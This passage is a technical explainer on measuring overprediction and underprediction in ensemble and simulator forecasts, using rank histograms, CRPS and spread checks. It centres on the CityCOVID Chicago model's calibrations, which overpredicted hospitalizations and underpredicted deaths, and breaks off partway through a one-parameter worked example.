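# Overprediction and underprediction in simulator-based forecasts, and what they reveal about structural model error

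## How simulators make forecasts and how their bias is measured

A simulator is a computer program that turns parameter values and inputs into predicted outcomes, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the number of hospital patients next month. Scientists fit simulators to past data and then run them forward, and the forecasts often miss in a consistent direction. A simulator overpredicts when its forecasts are too high on average and underpredicts when they are too low. The same simulator can overpredict one outcome and underpredict another. CityCOVID, which simulated the movements and infections of 2.7 million Chicago residents during the COVID-19 pandemic, overpredicted hospitalizations and underpredicted deaths. Robertson, Safta and colleagues found this pattern with two different fitting methods and took it to indicate an error in the model itself (*Bayesian calibration of stochastic agent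 based model via random forest*, 2024).

The first step in that inference is to measure the bias and establish that it is real, rather than a side effect of an ensemble that is too narrow or of counting a few misses many times.

### A small epidemic

Suppose influenza reaches a town of 10,000 people, and a modeller writes a simulator with three rules. Each day, every person who has not yet had the disease catches it with probability $1 - e^{-\beta I/N}$, where $I$ is the number of infectious people, $N$ is the population and $\beta$ is the rate at which an infectious person passes the disease on. Each infectious person recovers with probability 1/7 a day. One infection in twenty leads to a hospital admission. Without the hospital rule, this is a stochastic SIR model, named after its susceptible, infectious and recovered groups. *Staying on Track* (2025) uses such a model as a testbed before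 turning to CityCOVID, and calls it too simplistic to capture many features of real epidemics, but it is sufficient for defining terms here.

The numbers $\beta$, 1/7 and 1/20 are parameters, which determine how the simulated disease behaves. The population and the ten infected travellers who start the outbreak are inputs, which are facts about this town that the modeller supplies.

The rules involve chance. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the ten travellers infect an average of three people on the first day, but one run may produce one new infection and another six. Early infections double roughly every five days, so a slow or quick start shifts the whole epidemic later or earlier. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random draws, so each seed gives one possible history of the outbreak. In CityCOVID, the seed changes who is infected first, how long infections last, which contacts transmit the virus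 and where people go. An ensemble is a set of runs that differ in seed, parameters, starting state or model.

Modellers sometimes average simulator runs over random seeds. Robertson and colleagues averaged 50 seeds for each parameter setting when they prepared CityCOVID runs for their fitting. An average of 50 runs has about a seventh of the random scatter of a single run, whereas the real epidemic is a single history with its full scatter.

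The modeller in the town does not know $\beta$, but has the hospital's daily admissions for the first 40 days. Calibration means fitting a simulator's unknown parameters to observations like these. Meteorologists also use "calibration" for the statistical agreement between forecasts and observations, which is also called reliability. If the modeller takes the recovery probability of 1/7 from the medical literature and does not change it during fitting, it is a fixed parameter.

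In a Bayesian calibration the modeller starts with a prior, a probability distribution for $\beta$ before seeing the data; it might spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.4. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded admissions for each value of $\beta$. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior:

$$\text{posterior}(\beta) \propto \text{likelihood}(\text{admissions} \mid \beta) \times \text{prior}(\beta).$$

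The posterior might put most of its weight between 0.27 and 0.33. To find the posterior, the modeller has to run the simulator at many parameter values. For the town, that takes seconds. An earlier calibration of CityCOVID needed just over 32,000 runs and 420,000 core-hours on a supercomputer, or about 13 core-hours a run. When runs take this much computing, modellers often train a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, on a limited number of simulator runs and use the surrogate for fitting instead.

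After calibration, the modeller draws, say, 500 values of $\beta$ from the posterior and runs the model at each to produce an ensemble called the pushforward. Its width reflects the remaining uncertainty about the parameters and, if the seeds vary too, the simulator's own randomness. Recorded admissions also scatter for reasons the simulator does not model, such as late forms, miscoded diagnoses and weekend backlogs. The modeller estimates the size of that scatter along with $\beta$ during calibration. Adding random noise of the estimated size to every run in the pushforward gives the posterior predictive, which is a forecast of the admissions the hospital will record.

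### Where error enters

The standard way to relate a simulator to data adds a term for the simulator's own failings. Wilkinson and Lanyon (2023), in *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*, write it in essentially this form:

$$y = f(x^*) + d + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the observation, $f(x^*)$ is the simulator's output at its best parameter values $x^*$, $d$ is the discrepancy between reality and that output, and $\varepsilon$ is observation noise. The approach goes back to *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), in which Kennedy and O'Hagan set out to correct predictions for the inadequacy that remains even at the best-fitting parameter values.

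Nobody knows $x^*$, of course. The modeller has an estimate $\hat{x}$, so the gap between observation and forecast has one more part:

$$y - f(\hat{x}) = \big[f(x^*) - f(\hat{x})\big] + d + \varepsilon.$$

In the town, error can get into that gap in at least six places.

- The equations may be wrong. The rules let everyone mix with everyone, and if one school accounts for half the infections, perhaps no value of $\beta$ gives a curve of the right shape. Error of this sort, which no acceptable parameter setting removes, is structural error.
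- A parameter value may be wrong. An elderly town sends more than one patient in twenty to hospital.
- The inputs may be wrong: thirty infected travellers arrived, and the modeller entered ten.
- The fitting may go astray, because the surrogate is inaccurate or the search stops too soon.
- Chance may intervene. The simulator is right, but the real outbreak had an unusually quick start.
- The hospital may mismeasure, for instance by counting patients who tested positive after admission for a broken leg.

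These places do not match the terms of the equation one for one. Faulty fitting enters through the bracket. The term $d$ includes error from wrong equations, and also from wrong inputs and wrong fixed parameters unless the modeller represents those separately, because $x^*$ is the best setting of only the parameters that the calibration could adjust. Chance also complicates the match, because a stochastic simulator run at $x^*$ gives a distribution of outcomes and the town experiences only one draw from it. Finally, the noise term averages zero only by assumption, and consistent miscounting would shift every record in the same direction.

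The modeller can measure the total gap between the simulator and the observations directly, but cannot tell from the data how much of it comes from the parameter values and how much from model discrepancy. As Wilkinson and Lanyon point out, for any parameter value there is some discrepancy that makes up the difference.

### Bias and spread

Bias is the average signed gap. If $\bar{x}_t$ is the mean of the ensemble on day $t$ and $y_t$ is the observation, then over $T$ days

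$$b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\bar{x}_t - y_t).$$

A positive $b$ means overprediction. If the forecasts average 24 admissions a day and the hospital admits an average of 18, the bias is +6. Because bias keeps the sign of each error, errors in opposite directions cancel. A forecast that is 6 too high one day and 6 too low the next has no bias, even though its average absolute error is the same as that of a forecast that is always 6 too high.

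An ensemble's spread is how far its members lie from one another, and it is distinct from bias. An ensemble can be right on average and still be too narrow, so that observations keep falling outside it, sometimes above and sometimes below. Forecasters call such an ensemble underdispersed, and shifting it up or down does not correct the problem.

A common check does not separate the two properties. In a reliable ensemble, the observation behaves like another draw from the ensemble. If each draw has variance $\sigma^2$, the observation contributes $\sigma^2$ to the squared error of the ensemble mean, and the mean of $n$ members contributes $\sigma^2/n$. The average squared error should therefore equal the average ensemble variance times $(n+1)/n$. Weather centres check this routinely. Roberts and Leutbecher (2025), in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, express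 it as a ratio of spread to error that tends to one for a reliable ensemble.

An unbiased nine-member ensemble with the right spread and a variance of 16 has an expected squared error of 17.8. If every forecast is 6 too high, the bias adds 36 and raises the squared error to 53.8. A modeller who only compares the squared error with the variance will then conclude that the ensemble is far too narrow, although its spread is still right. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, describe this confusion as seldom acknowledged. One remedy is to remove the average bias before making the comparison, and also to subtract the variance of the measurement error when the forecasts are checked against imperfect observations. They also show that tuning an ensemble to satisfy such checks can make the forecasts worse while the check results improve.

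### The rank histogram

A rank histogram shows both bias and spread. Suppose nine runs forecast a hospital's admissions for one day as 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 23, and 26. The observed number can fall below all nine forecasts, in one of the eight gaps between them, or above them all, which gives ten possible ranks. If the hospital admits 19 people, five forecasts lie below the observation, so its rank is 6. If it admits 20, the observation ties with a forecast, and the modeller picks rank 6 or 7 at random. Ties are common in counts and in rainfall, where many values are zero, and *IRENE* (2026), a paper on short-range rain forecasts for Italy, includes a random number in its rank formula.

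The modeller repeats this for many forecasts and counts how often each rank occurs. If the ensemble is reliable, the observation and the nine members are ten draws from one distribution, so the observation is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, and each rank should occur in about a tenth of the forecasts. Departures from this flat histogram have typical shapes. The table gives the counts expected from 220 independent forecasts in simple versions of each case.

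| Forecasts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 5.5 |
| Overprediction | 40 | 36 | 32 | 28 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Underprediction | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 | 40 | 7.0 |
| Too little spread | 46 | 30 | 18 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 18 | 30 | 46 | 5.5 |
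| Too much spread | 10 | 18 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 30 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 10 | 5.5 |

(The underprediction row, for example, assumes that the chance of an observation landing at a given percentile of the forecast distribution grows in proportion to the percentile.)

When forecasts are too high, observations rank low in the ensemble and the counts pile up on the left of the histogram; when forecasts are too low, they pile up on the right. Too little spread produces a U shape and too much produces a dome, but neither moves the mean rank from 5.5. Real ensembles often combine these faults. For example, a narrow ensemble that also underpredicts produces a lopsided U. For this reason, *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather model, treats the histogram's shape as evidence of spread only when bias is fairly small.

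Chance makes any real histogram uneven. With 220 independent forecasts, the count at each rank varies with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so a count of 15 or 30 is unremarkable. The usual chi-squared test adds up the squared departures from 22 and divides by 22. For the underprediction row this gives 60, against a threshold of about 17 for significance at the 5 per cent level. With 20 forecasts, the expected count at each rank would be only two, so it is better to merge ranks into a few broader bins.

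### A score for the whole forecast

Ranks discard distances. An observation one admission above the highest member and an observation a hundred above it both get rank 10. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, keeps the distances. Let $F(z)$ be the share of the ensemble at or below the value $z$, and let $\mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}$ be a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observation $y$. The score is the area under the squared gap between the two curves:

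$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, give an equivalent form that is easier to compute from an ensemble:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the ensemble. In words, it is the average distance from the members to the observation, less half the average distance between members. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and the unit is that of the observation. For a single forecast with no spread, the score is simply the absolute error.

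For the nine forecasts above and an observation of 19, the average distance to the observation is 3.67 and half the average distance between members is 2.42. Subtracting the second from the first gives a score of 1.25 admissions. Adding 8 to every member raises the score to 5.02. Tripling each member's distance from the middle one instead raises it to 3.52. The score penalizes both bias and incorrect spread, so the source of the error and the direction of any bias cannot be determined from the score alone.

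The score is also strictly proper: on average, a forecaster gets the lowest score by issuing the distribution that the outcomes really follow, and by no other forecast. (Some authors reverse the sign so that high scores are good, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, which is worth checking before comparing numbers across papers.)

### Opposite biases that cancel

The overprediction and underprediction rows of the table sum to 44 at every rank, so combining them gives a perfectly flat histogram even though all the forecasts are biased. Pooling a simulator's overpredictions of hospitalizations with its underpredictions of deaths could produce the same result.

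Hamill pointed out in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that unreliable ensembles can produce flat histograms. Gneiting and colleagues turned his example into an experiment with exact numbers. Each day the true distribution of the outcome is a normal distribution with variance 1 and a centre that changes from day to day. A master forecaster picks one of three students at random to make the forecast. One student places the centre half a unit too high, another places it half a unit too low, and the third gets the centre right but uses a variance of 1.69. The two biased students together produce a shallow U-shaped histogram, which almost exactly offsets the dome produced by the third student's wide forecasts. In the long run the cumulative frequencies depart from those of a flat histogram by at most 0.0032. Over 10,000 forecasts, intervals meant to contain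 90 per cent of outcomes contained 89.5 per cent of them, so checking coverage doesn't reveal the errors either. The CRPS does distinguish the master forecaster, who averages 0.61, from an ideal forecaster who issues the true distribution every day and averages 0.56.

The cancellation need not involve different forecasters or different outcomes. Consider an ensemble that swings too far: too high whenever the true value is going to be high, too low whenever it is going to be low. Its average bias is zero. Write $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ for the long-run variance of a member and of the truth, $C$ for the covariance between two members, and $K$ for the covariance between a member and the truth. A little algebra shows that the spread check described earlier comes out at

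$$\frac{n+1}{n}\,(\text{mean ensemble variance}) - (\text{mean squared error}) = (\sigma_x^2 - \sigma_y^2) - 2(C - K).$$

A reliable ensemble makes both brackets zero. But the result is also zero if the members' variance is too large by 4 and their covariance with each other is too large by 2. Dirkson and Buehner show that the rank histogram can also be flat with this kind of structure, and that this is plausible in operational weather forecasts. They recommend testing the long-run mean, the long-run variance and the correlations separately.

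The older remedy is to examine the forecasts in groups. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, distinguishes overall bias from conditional bias, which varies by category of forecast. Epidemic forecasts are naturally grouped by outcome (admissions, deaths) and by phase (growth, peak, decline). Grouping also helps interpret a U-shaped histogram, because strong biases in opposite directions fill both end ranks. Hamill warned that conditional bias may cause the U shape, which most readers attribute to a lack of spread.

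### Ensembles without measurement noise

Observations contain noise that a pushforward leaves out. Suppose the town's simulator is exactly right, the remaining uncertainty about its parameters gives the forecast a standard deviation of 1 admission, and recorded counts scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 5. A nine-member ensemble then spans about 3 admissions, and roughly 77 per cent of the records fall outside it, compared with 20 per cent for a reliable ensemble of the same size. The misses divide evenly between high and low, so the forecast is unbiased, but its rank histogram is a steep U because a noiseless forecast is being compared with noisy data.

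Rank histograms are also hard to interpret when the ensemble is very narrow. If the members almost coincide, nearly every observation takes rank 1 or rank 10, so the histogram shows little more than how many observations fell below the ensemble and how many fell above it. If the noise is also small, forecasts that are two admissions a day too low fill rank 10 as completely as forecasts that are two hundred too low. Even an extreme histogram of a pushforward therefore doesn't show how large the bias is, which has to be measured with $b$, in patients or deaths.

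The usual correction is to add the noise, which gives the posterior predictive. In Robertson and colleagues' surrogate-based fit of CityCOVID, the pushforward from 500 posterior draws was a narrow band that followed the general trend of the daily counts. Once they added the fitted noise, the band covered almost all the observations. They concluded that parameter uncertainty alone explained very little of the data's variability.

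That coverage deserves some suspicion, though, because their statistical model has a simulator term and a noise term but no discrepancy term. The estimated noise therefore absorbed any lasting gap between CityCOVID's output and the Chicago data, which widened the posterior predictive band. Such a band can contain nearly every observation even when most of them lie in its upper half. It is safer to estimate the noise from something other than the misfit, such as a hospital's record of later corrections, and in any case to check which side of the band's centre the observations fall on.

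### Days that repeat one another

The table's calculations assumed that the 220 forecasts were independent, but errors on successive days of an epidemic are far from independent. If the simulator is too low on Tuesday, it will probably be too low on Wednesday.

Marzban, Wang and colleagues simulated the effect of correlation over time in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*. They generated series of 1,000 time steps in which each value carried over 0.7 of the previous one, and drew the forecasts and observations from the same process, so the forecasts were unbiased by construction. One of the resulting histograms still had a pronounced slope, which most readers would take for clear evidence of bias. It was an extreme case, and 20 repetitions taken together were consistent with a flat histogram. Correlation made the chance unevenness larger and more regular in appearance, but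 did not introduce a bias.

If the correlation between one day's error and the next day's is $\phi$, and the correlation decays geometrically over longer gaps, then $T$ days provide roughly as much information about the average error as $T(1-\phi)/(1+\phi)$ independent days. For 95 days, that is about 17 independent days if the correlation is 0.7, and 5 if it is 0.9. Smoothing the data increases the correlation. Robertson and colleagues fitted CityCOVID to seven-day rolling averages. Adjacent seven-day windows share six of their days, so their errors have a correlation of 6/7 even if the daily errors are independent. Ninety-five days contain only 13 complete weeks that do not overlap.

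Rank histograms of cumulative counts are even more misleading, because early errors carry over into later totals. Suppose a simulator's ensemble mean misses 20 deaths in the first ten days of a 95-day record and then gets every later day right. Its cumulative total stays 20 too low for the remaining 85 days. If no ensemble member's total is more than 10 above the mean, the observed total ranks above every member on each of those days. The histogram then looks like strong evidence of persistent underprediction, even though the mean underpredicted daily deaths only in the first ten days. Converting the totals into daily deaths removes this carry-over, but not the correlation between neighbouring days.

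To account for that correlation, Marzban and colleagues resample the record in blocks long enough to be nearly independent of each other, then rebuild the histogram from each resampled record to see how much the bars vary. They used blocks of about three months on 19 years of weather forecasts, but a 95-day epidemic record is only long enough for one such block.

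## The Chicago COVID-19 model that overpredicted hospitalizations and underpredicted deaths

CityCOVID's 95-day record, from 2 March to 4 June 2020, covers Chicago's first wave of COVID-19. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory outside the city, began using the simulator that March and gave its forecasts to city and state health officials. The Chicago health department used the simulator's estimates of how much masks and distancing had reduced transmission when it briefed aldermen before the partial reopening on 3 June.

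Three published calibrations fit CityCOVID to this wave. Jonathan Ozik and Nicholson Collier of Argonne worked on all three, and a group at Sandia National Laboratories led the second and third.

### The simulated city

CityCOVID is an agent-based model, which means it represents each resident as a separate agent with an age, a home and a daily schedule. *A Population Data-Driven Workflow for COVID-19 Modeling and Learning* (Ozik, Wozniak and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agents move hour by hour among 1.2 million places, including households, schools, workplaces, hospitals, nursing homes and jails. Their schedules come from two national surveys of how Americans spend their time. A susceptible agent has some chance of infection each hour it shares a place with an infectious one. Masks and distance lower that chance.

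Each agent is susceptible, exposed, presymptomatic, infected with or without symptoms, hospitalized, recovered or deceased. The probabilities of moving between these states depend on the agent's age. The simulator draws the length of each infection and hospital stay from a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values and occasionally produces unusually long ones.

### Beds and deaths

The researchers compared the simulator with the daily number of hospital beds occupied by Chicago residents with COVID-19 and the number of deaths among residents attributed to the disease. They did not use case counts, which were unreliable early in 2020 because tests were so scarce.

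The bed count is a daily census, so a patient who stays ten days appears in it ten times. The simulator can therefore overpredict it by admitting too many people or by keeping them too long. Ozik and colleagues describe the death series as covering deaths "in and out of hospitals", as does *A Portfolio Approach to Massively Parallel Bayesian Optimization* (Binois, Collier and Ozik, 2025), so some of the people in it never occupied one of the beds in the other series.

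Robertson and colleagues received the deaths as a running total. Before fitting, they converted both the death and bed-occupancy series into daily changes, because the large totals at the end of the death curve would otherwise have dominated the fit. For deaths, the daily change is the number of people who died that day. For beds, it is admissions minus discharges and deaths in hospital, so it turns negative once the wards begin to empty. The paper calls this net change in occupancy the daily count of hospitalizations.

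### Fitting nine parameters by trial runs

The first calibration used approximate Bayesian computation, a family of methods for simulators whose likelihood is too complicated to write down. The modeller draws parameter values from the prior, runs the simulator with them, and keeps the values whose output is close enough to the data. The distribution of the kept values approximates the posterior. Sequential versions repeat this in rounds, drawing new values near those kept in the previous round so that fewer runs are wasted.

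The Argonne team began with one sequential method and later switched to another, incremental mixture approximate Bayesian computation (IMABC). IMABC converged faster and could resume after a supercomputer failure. Robertson and colleagues later used the IMABC fit for comparison.

Before fitting, the team ran a sensitivity analysis that identified the nine parameters with the most effect on beds and deaths. The table gives the range that Ozik and colleagues searched for each parameter and lists the four parameters that the Sandia group fitted later.

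| Parameter | Range in 2021 | Range in the later fits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents infected at the start | 60 to 190 | not fitted |
| Hourly chance of transmission between two agents in one place | 0.03 to 0.1 | 0.046 to 0.069 |
| Size of the seasonal effect | 0 to 0.3 | not fitted |
| Adjustment for the ratio of infectious to susceptible people in a place | 0.5 to 1 | not fitted |
| Infectivity while isolating at home | 0.2 to 0.7 | not fitted |
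| Infectivity while isolating in a nursing home | 0.1 to 0.7 | not fitted |
| Timing of the first infections | 300 to 700 | 31 to 59 |
| Staying at home | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.939 to 0.981 |
| Protective behaviour | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.407 to 0.492 |

(The ranges in the last three rows do not overlap, so the papers must define or scale those parameters differently. In 2021, for example, the timing parameter was the simulated hour that corresponded to 27 March.)

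All nine parameters concern how the virus spreads. The probability that a hospital patient dies and the length of hospital stays were held fixed in all three calibrations.

The 2021 fit also gave recent days more weight than early ones, because its main purpose was forecasting. Ozik and colleagues discounted errors in the bed count by 2 per cent for each day back in time and errors in deaths by 5 per cent. At those rates, an error in deaths loses half its weight in about two weeks, and an error in the bed count loses half in about five weeks. On the first day of a 95-day record, an error in deaths has less than 1 per cent of the weight of one on the last day. A simulator fitted this way could miss most of the deaths in March with almost no effect on its score.

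The IMABC calibration took 32,000 runs and 420,000 core-hours, although *Staying on Track* puts the number of runs at about 35,000. According to Robertson and colleagues, the average of the calibrated runs matched the data well, and the forecasts were accurate enough to support the public health response.

Alongside these fits, Ozik and colleagues searched for parameter settings that minimized the errors in hospital beds and deaths together. They found a Pareto front, a set of settings where one error could fall only if the other rose. They ran each setting at least ten times, because a single run can by chance come much closer to the data than the setting does on average. Such runs made the first estimate of the front too optimistic, and the estimated errors rose as more runs came in. The public archive of CityCOVID runs from this and related work contains 217,078 simulations at 8,368 parameter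 settings, according to Binois and colleagues.

### Fitting four parameters with a random forest

Robertson and colleagues wanted a full Bayesian calibration, which evaluates the likelihood at tens of thousands of parameter values one after another. CityCOVID is far too slow for that, so they built a surrogate.

Robertson and colleagues first reduced the nine parameters to four. They trained a random forest on the existing IMABC runs, measured how much its predictions depended on each parameter, and kept the four that mattered most. A random forest averages the predictions of a set of decision trees, each of which uses a series of yes-or-no questions to split the parameter space into regions and predicts one output for each region.

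They then chose 700 settings of the four parameters, spread evenly over the ranges in the table, and ran CityCOVID with 50 seeds at each. They trained the surrogate on the averages over seeds. The 35,000 runs were slightly more than the IMABC calibration had needed, but the surrogate saves computation later, during the fitting.

The averaged curves are smooth and similar to one another, so principal component analysis can describe each pair of bed and death curves as a weighted sum of a few standard shapes. Four shapes captured more than 95 per cent of the variation among the 700 settings. The surrogate used a new forest of 500 trees to predict the four weights from the four parameters, instead of predicting the 95 daily values of each series separately. On runs not used in training, its median error was under 5 per cent, with larger relative errors in the first weeks, when the counts were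 small.

For the fitting, Robertson and colleagues assumed that each day's observation equals the simulator's output plus normally distributed noise, independent from day to day. If $S_h$ and $S_d$ are the sums of squared gaps between simulator and data for hospitalizations and deaths, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_d$ are the sizes of the noise, then over $n$ days the logarithm of the likelihood is

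$$\log \mathcal{L} = -\frac{S_h}{2\sigma_h^2} - \frac{S_d}{2\sigma_d^2} - n\log(2\pi\sigma_h\sigma_d).$$

Every day has the same weight in these sums, unlike in the 2021 fit. The relative influence of the two outcomes depends on the noise sizes, which Robertson and colleagues estimated along with the parameters. An outcome that the simulator fits badly gets a large $\sigma$, which reduces its influence on the parameters.

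They explored the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The algorithm starts at one parameter setting and proposes a nearby one. It always accepts the proposal if the posterior probability is higher there. If the probability is lower, it sometimes accepts, but less often when the drop is larger. Over many steps, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They ran the chain for 50,000 steps. For three of the four parameters, the posterior was narrower than the one from IMABC. The data barely constrained protective behaviour, whose posterior stayed nearly flat.

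### The results in the full simulator

A surrogate can forecast well even when its simulator does not, so Robertson and colleagues ran CityCOVID itself at 100 parameter settings drawn from the posterior, again averaging over 50 seeds at each. They compared the resulting pushforward with a 1,158-member pushforward from the IMABC calibration.

| Measure (lower is better) | Hospitalizations, IMABC | Hospitalizations, MCMC | Deaths, IMABC | Deaths, MCMC |
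|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 39.74 | 47.85 | 42.53 | 34.96 |
| Deviance information criterion | 685.79 | 596.50 | 16.40 | 9.95 |
| Rank histogram: KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Rank histogram: chi-squared distance | 41.00 | 24.13 | 114.75 | 95.06 |
| Rank histogram: Wasserstein distance | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The MCMC calibration's CRPS is about 20 per cent worse than IMABC's for hospitalizations and about 18 per cent better for deaths. The deviance information criterion, which combines the misfit with a penalty for the effective number of parameters, is better for MCMC on both outcomes. The last three rows are different measures of how far each rank histogram is from flat, and MCMC scores slightly better on all of them. With either method, the histogram for deaths is much further from flat than the one for hospitalizations, and this difference is much larger than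 the difference between the methods.

These distances do not measure the direction of a bias. Robertson and colleagues read the direction from the histograms, which showed "a general overprediction for hospitalizations and underprediction for deaths" under both calibrations. They add that deaths were always underpredicted.

Recorded deaths were probably above the middle of the ensemble on nearly every day, but often within its range, so the claim that the model "always" underpredicted them needs some qualification. The KL divergence compares the share of observations in each bin of the histogram, $V$, with the share in a flat one, $U$, by summing $V\log(V/U)$ over the bins. With ten bins, the divergence would be 2.3 if every observed value had been higher than every ensemble member. The reported values for deaths are 0.79 and 0.88. Observations spread evenly over the top 45 per cent of the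 ranks, with none below, would give about 0.8.

The surrogate showed this pattern less strongly. The rank histograms of its pushforward were roughly balanced between overprediction and underprediction, while the full simulator's were far more skewed. Robertson and colleagues conclude that the surrogate makes the calibration feasible but introduces some error.

### Daily deaths or total deaths

The skewed histogram for deaths could be based on daily deaths or running totals, and the difference matters because underpredicting deaths for two weeks can keep a running total too low for months. Robertson and colleagues fitted daily changes, and their plots of the surrogate's forecasts show daily counts. They do not label the full simulator's death curves as either, but judging by the scores in the table, the curves are probably running totals.

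Chicago recorded somewhat more than 2,000 COVID-19 deaths by early June 2020, an average of 20 to 30 a day over the 95 days. A forecast of zero deaths every day would have a CRPS equal to that daily average. The calibrated CityCOVID simulator scored 35 with MCMC and 43 with IMABC. If those scores were for daily deaths, it would have done worse than the zero-death forecast, which is hard to reconcile with curves that followed the data. The scores make more sense for cumulative deaths, because an average error of 35 or 43 is small relative to a total that climbs past 2,000.

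The histograms for the full simulator come from the same pushforward runs as the scores, so they probably show ranks of running totals too. If so, the balanced surrogate histogram and the skewed CityCOVID histogram may differ partly because the first is based on daily changes and the second on running totals. Readers can check this in the code that Robertson and colleagues released to reproduce the paper's results and plots.

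Earlier slides by the same group also suggest that timing matters. *Bayesian Calibration of Stochastic Agent Based Model via PCA Based Surrogate* (Robertson, Ray and Safta, 2024), prepared for a February 2024 conference, reports that CityCOVID overpredicted hospitalizations and underpredicted deaths "for early times", and that accuracy improved later. The July 2024 preprint does not limit the underprediction of deaths to early times, although it notes that the MCMC calibration was less accurate for hospitalizations early on and slightly more accurate for deaths late.

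### The diagnosis and the proposed remedy

Robertson and colleagues argue that the two calibrations used independent formulations of the estimation problem and different algorithms, yet had the same biases. They attribute these biases to "a model-form error in CityCOVID" that makes hospitalized people die at a lower rate in the simulation than they did in Chicago. Two separate questions are whether the calibrations were independent enough to support that conclusion and why one fitted simulator would overpredict hospitalizations while underpredicting deaths.

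Robertson and colleagues give this diagnosis in two sentences at the end of the results and report no test of it. For instance, they did not raise the death rate among hospital patients and rerun the simulator to see whether the bias went away.

Their conclusion also proposes a different repair. They write that both calibrations tend to overpredict or underpredict, and that future work will correct this by accounting more completely for the simulator's randomness. One option is to build surrogates for the spread of outcomes across seeds as well as the average. Another is to treat the seed as an input, so that the surrogate predicts individual histories. They also plan to combine surrogates with direct CityCOVID runs to reduce the surrogate's own error. None of these steps would change the rule that determines which hospital patients die. The February slides list similar work on randomness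 and note that the surrogate was inadequate for fitting runs with a fixed seed, but they contain no claim of a model-form error.

Robertson and colleagues published the paper in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2025. The published abstract describes improved predictive performance with less computation. Neither it nor the preprint's abstract mentions a model-form error, so the omission from the published version does not suggest that they withdrew the diagnosis.

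The Argonne team has since built a simpler simulator for routine use, because CityCOVID needs a supercomputer and expert staff. *Developing and Deploying a Use-Inspired Metapopulation Modeling Framework* (Fadikar, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes this model, MetaRVM, which follows groups of people instead of individuals. In MetaRVM, the proportion of hospitalized people who die is a single parameter, which a user could change to look for the fault that Robertson and colleagues diagnosed in CityCOVID.

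### A third calibration in 2025

The Sandia and Argonne researchers returned to CityCOVID in *Advancing Calibration for Stochastic Agent-Based Models in Epidemiology with Stein Variational Inference* (Robertson, Safta and colleagues, 2025). They used a new fitting method and replaced the random forest surrogate with a Gaussian process, which predicts the output at a new parameter setting from the training runs, giving more influence to runs at similar settings. The new surrogate's median error in cross-validation was 2.5 per cent.

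Robertson and colleagues used Stein variational inference instead of MCMC. This method moves a group of parameter settings, called particles, at once. Each particle takes small steps towards higher posterior probability, but the particles also repel each other, which stops them all from collecting at the peak. The team used 200 particles and ran the procedure from ten random starts, giving 2,000 settings in total. The whole calibration took about 45 minutes on a laptop. They also ran MCMC with the new surrogate, this time for 200,000 steps, to compare the two fitting methods.

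The new surrogate learned from the same 700 parameter settings and 50-seed averages as the 2024 set-up. The four parameters, their ranges, the two data series and the form of the likelihood also stayed the same. The main difference within the likelihood was that the Stein method fixed the noise sizes $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_d$, while MCMC estimated them.

Changing the surrogate changed the posterior. With the Gaussian process, the MCMC posterior for the time of the first infections had separate peaks at about 48, 72 and 96 hours. (The paper lists the range of this parameter as 31 to 59, so the two sets of numbers cannot be on the same scale.) The peaks occur because CityCOVID introduces infections only at the start of a day, so the exact hour within the day makes no difference. The random forest calibration had produced no such peaks, and Robertson and colleagues attribute the difference to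 the Gaussian process's greater flexibility and accuracy. The posterior from the Stein method was much broader and only slightly peaked.

The two methods had almost the same CRPS in the surrogate's forecasts. Robertson and colleagues then ran settings from both posteriors through the full CityCOVID model. The Stein ensemble was wider and scored slightly better. They attribute the better score to the ensemble's balance of precision and accuracy given noisy data.

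The 2025 paper describes the rank histograms from the Stein method as slightly more centred than those from MCMC. These histograms are for the surrogate's forecasts with the fitted noise added, whereas the skewed histograms of 2024 came from CityCOVID itself, without noise. The surrogate's histograms could therefore be more centred even if the bias in the full simulator is unchanged. The 2025 paper does not repeat the claim that CityCOVID has a model-form error, and it offers no other explanation for why the model underpredicted deaths.

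## Why a fitted simulator errs in opposite directions on different outcomes

A fitted simulator can overpredict one outcome and underpredict another, as CityCOVID did with hospitalizations and deaths. This can happen when the same parameter drives both outcomes and no single value fits both. The best fit is then a compromise that is too high for one outcome and too low for the other. Even a simulator with only one adjustable parameter can err this way.

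### One parameter and two outcomes

Let $\theta$ be the number of people in an epidemic who become ill enough to need a hospital. The simulator sends all of them to hospital, and 10 per cent of them die:

$$H = \theta, \qquad D = 0.10\,\theta.$$

The 10 per cent is fixed, so the calibration can adjust only $\theta$. The records show 1,000 hospitalizations and 150 deaths. $\theta$ would be 1,000 if fitted to the hospitalizations alone and 1,500 if fitted to the deaths alone.

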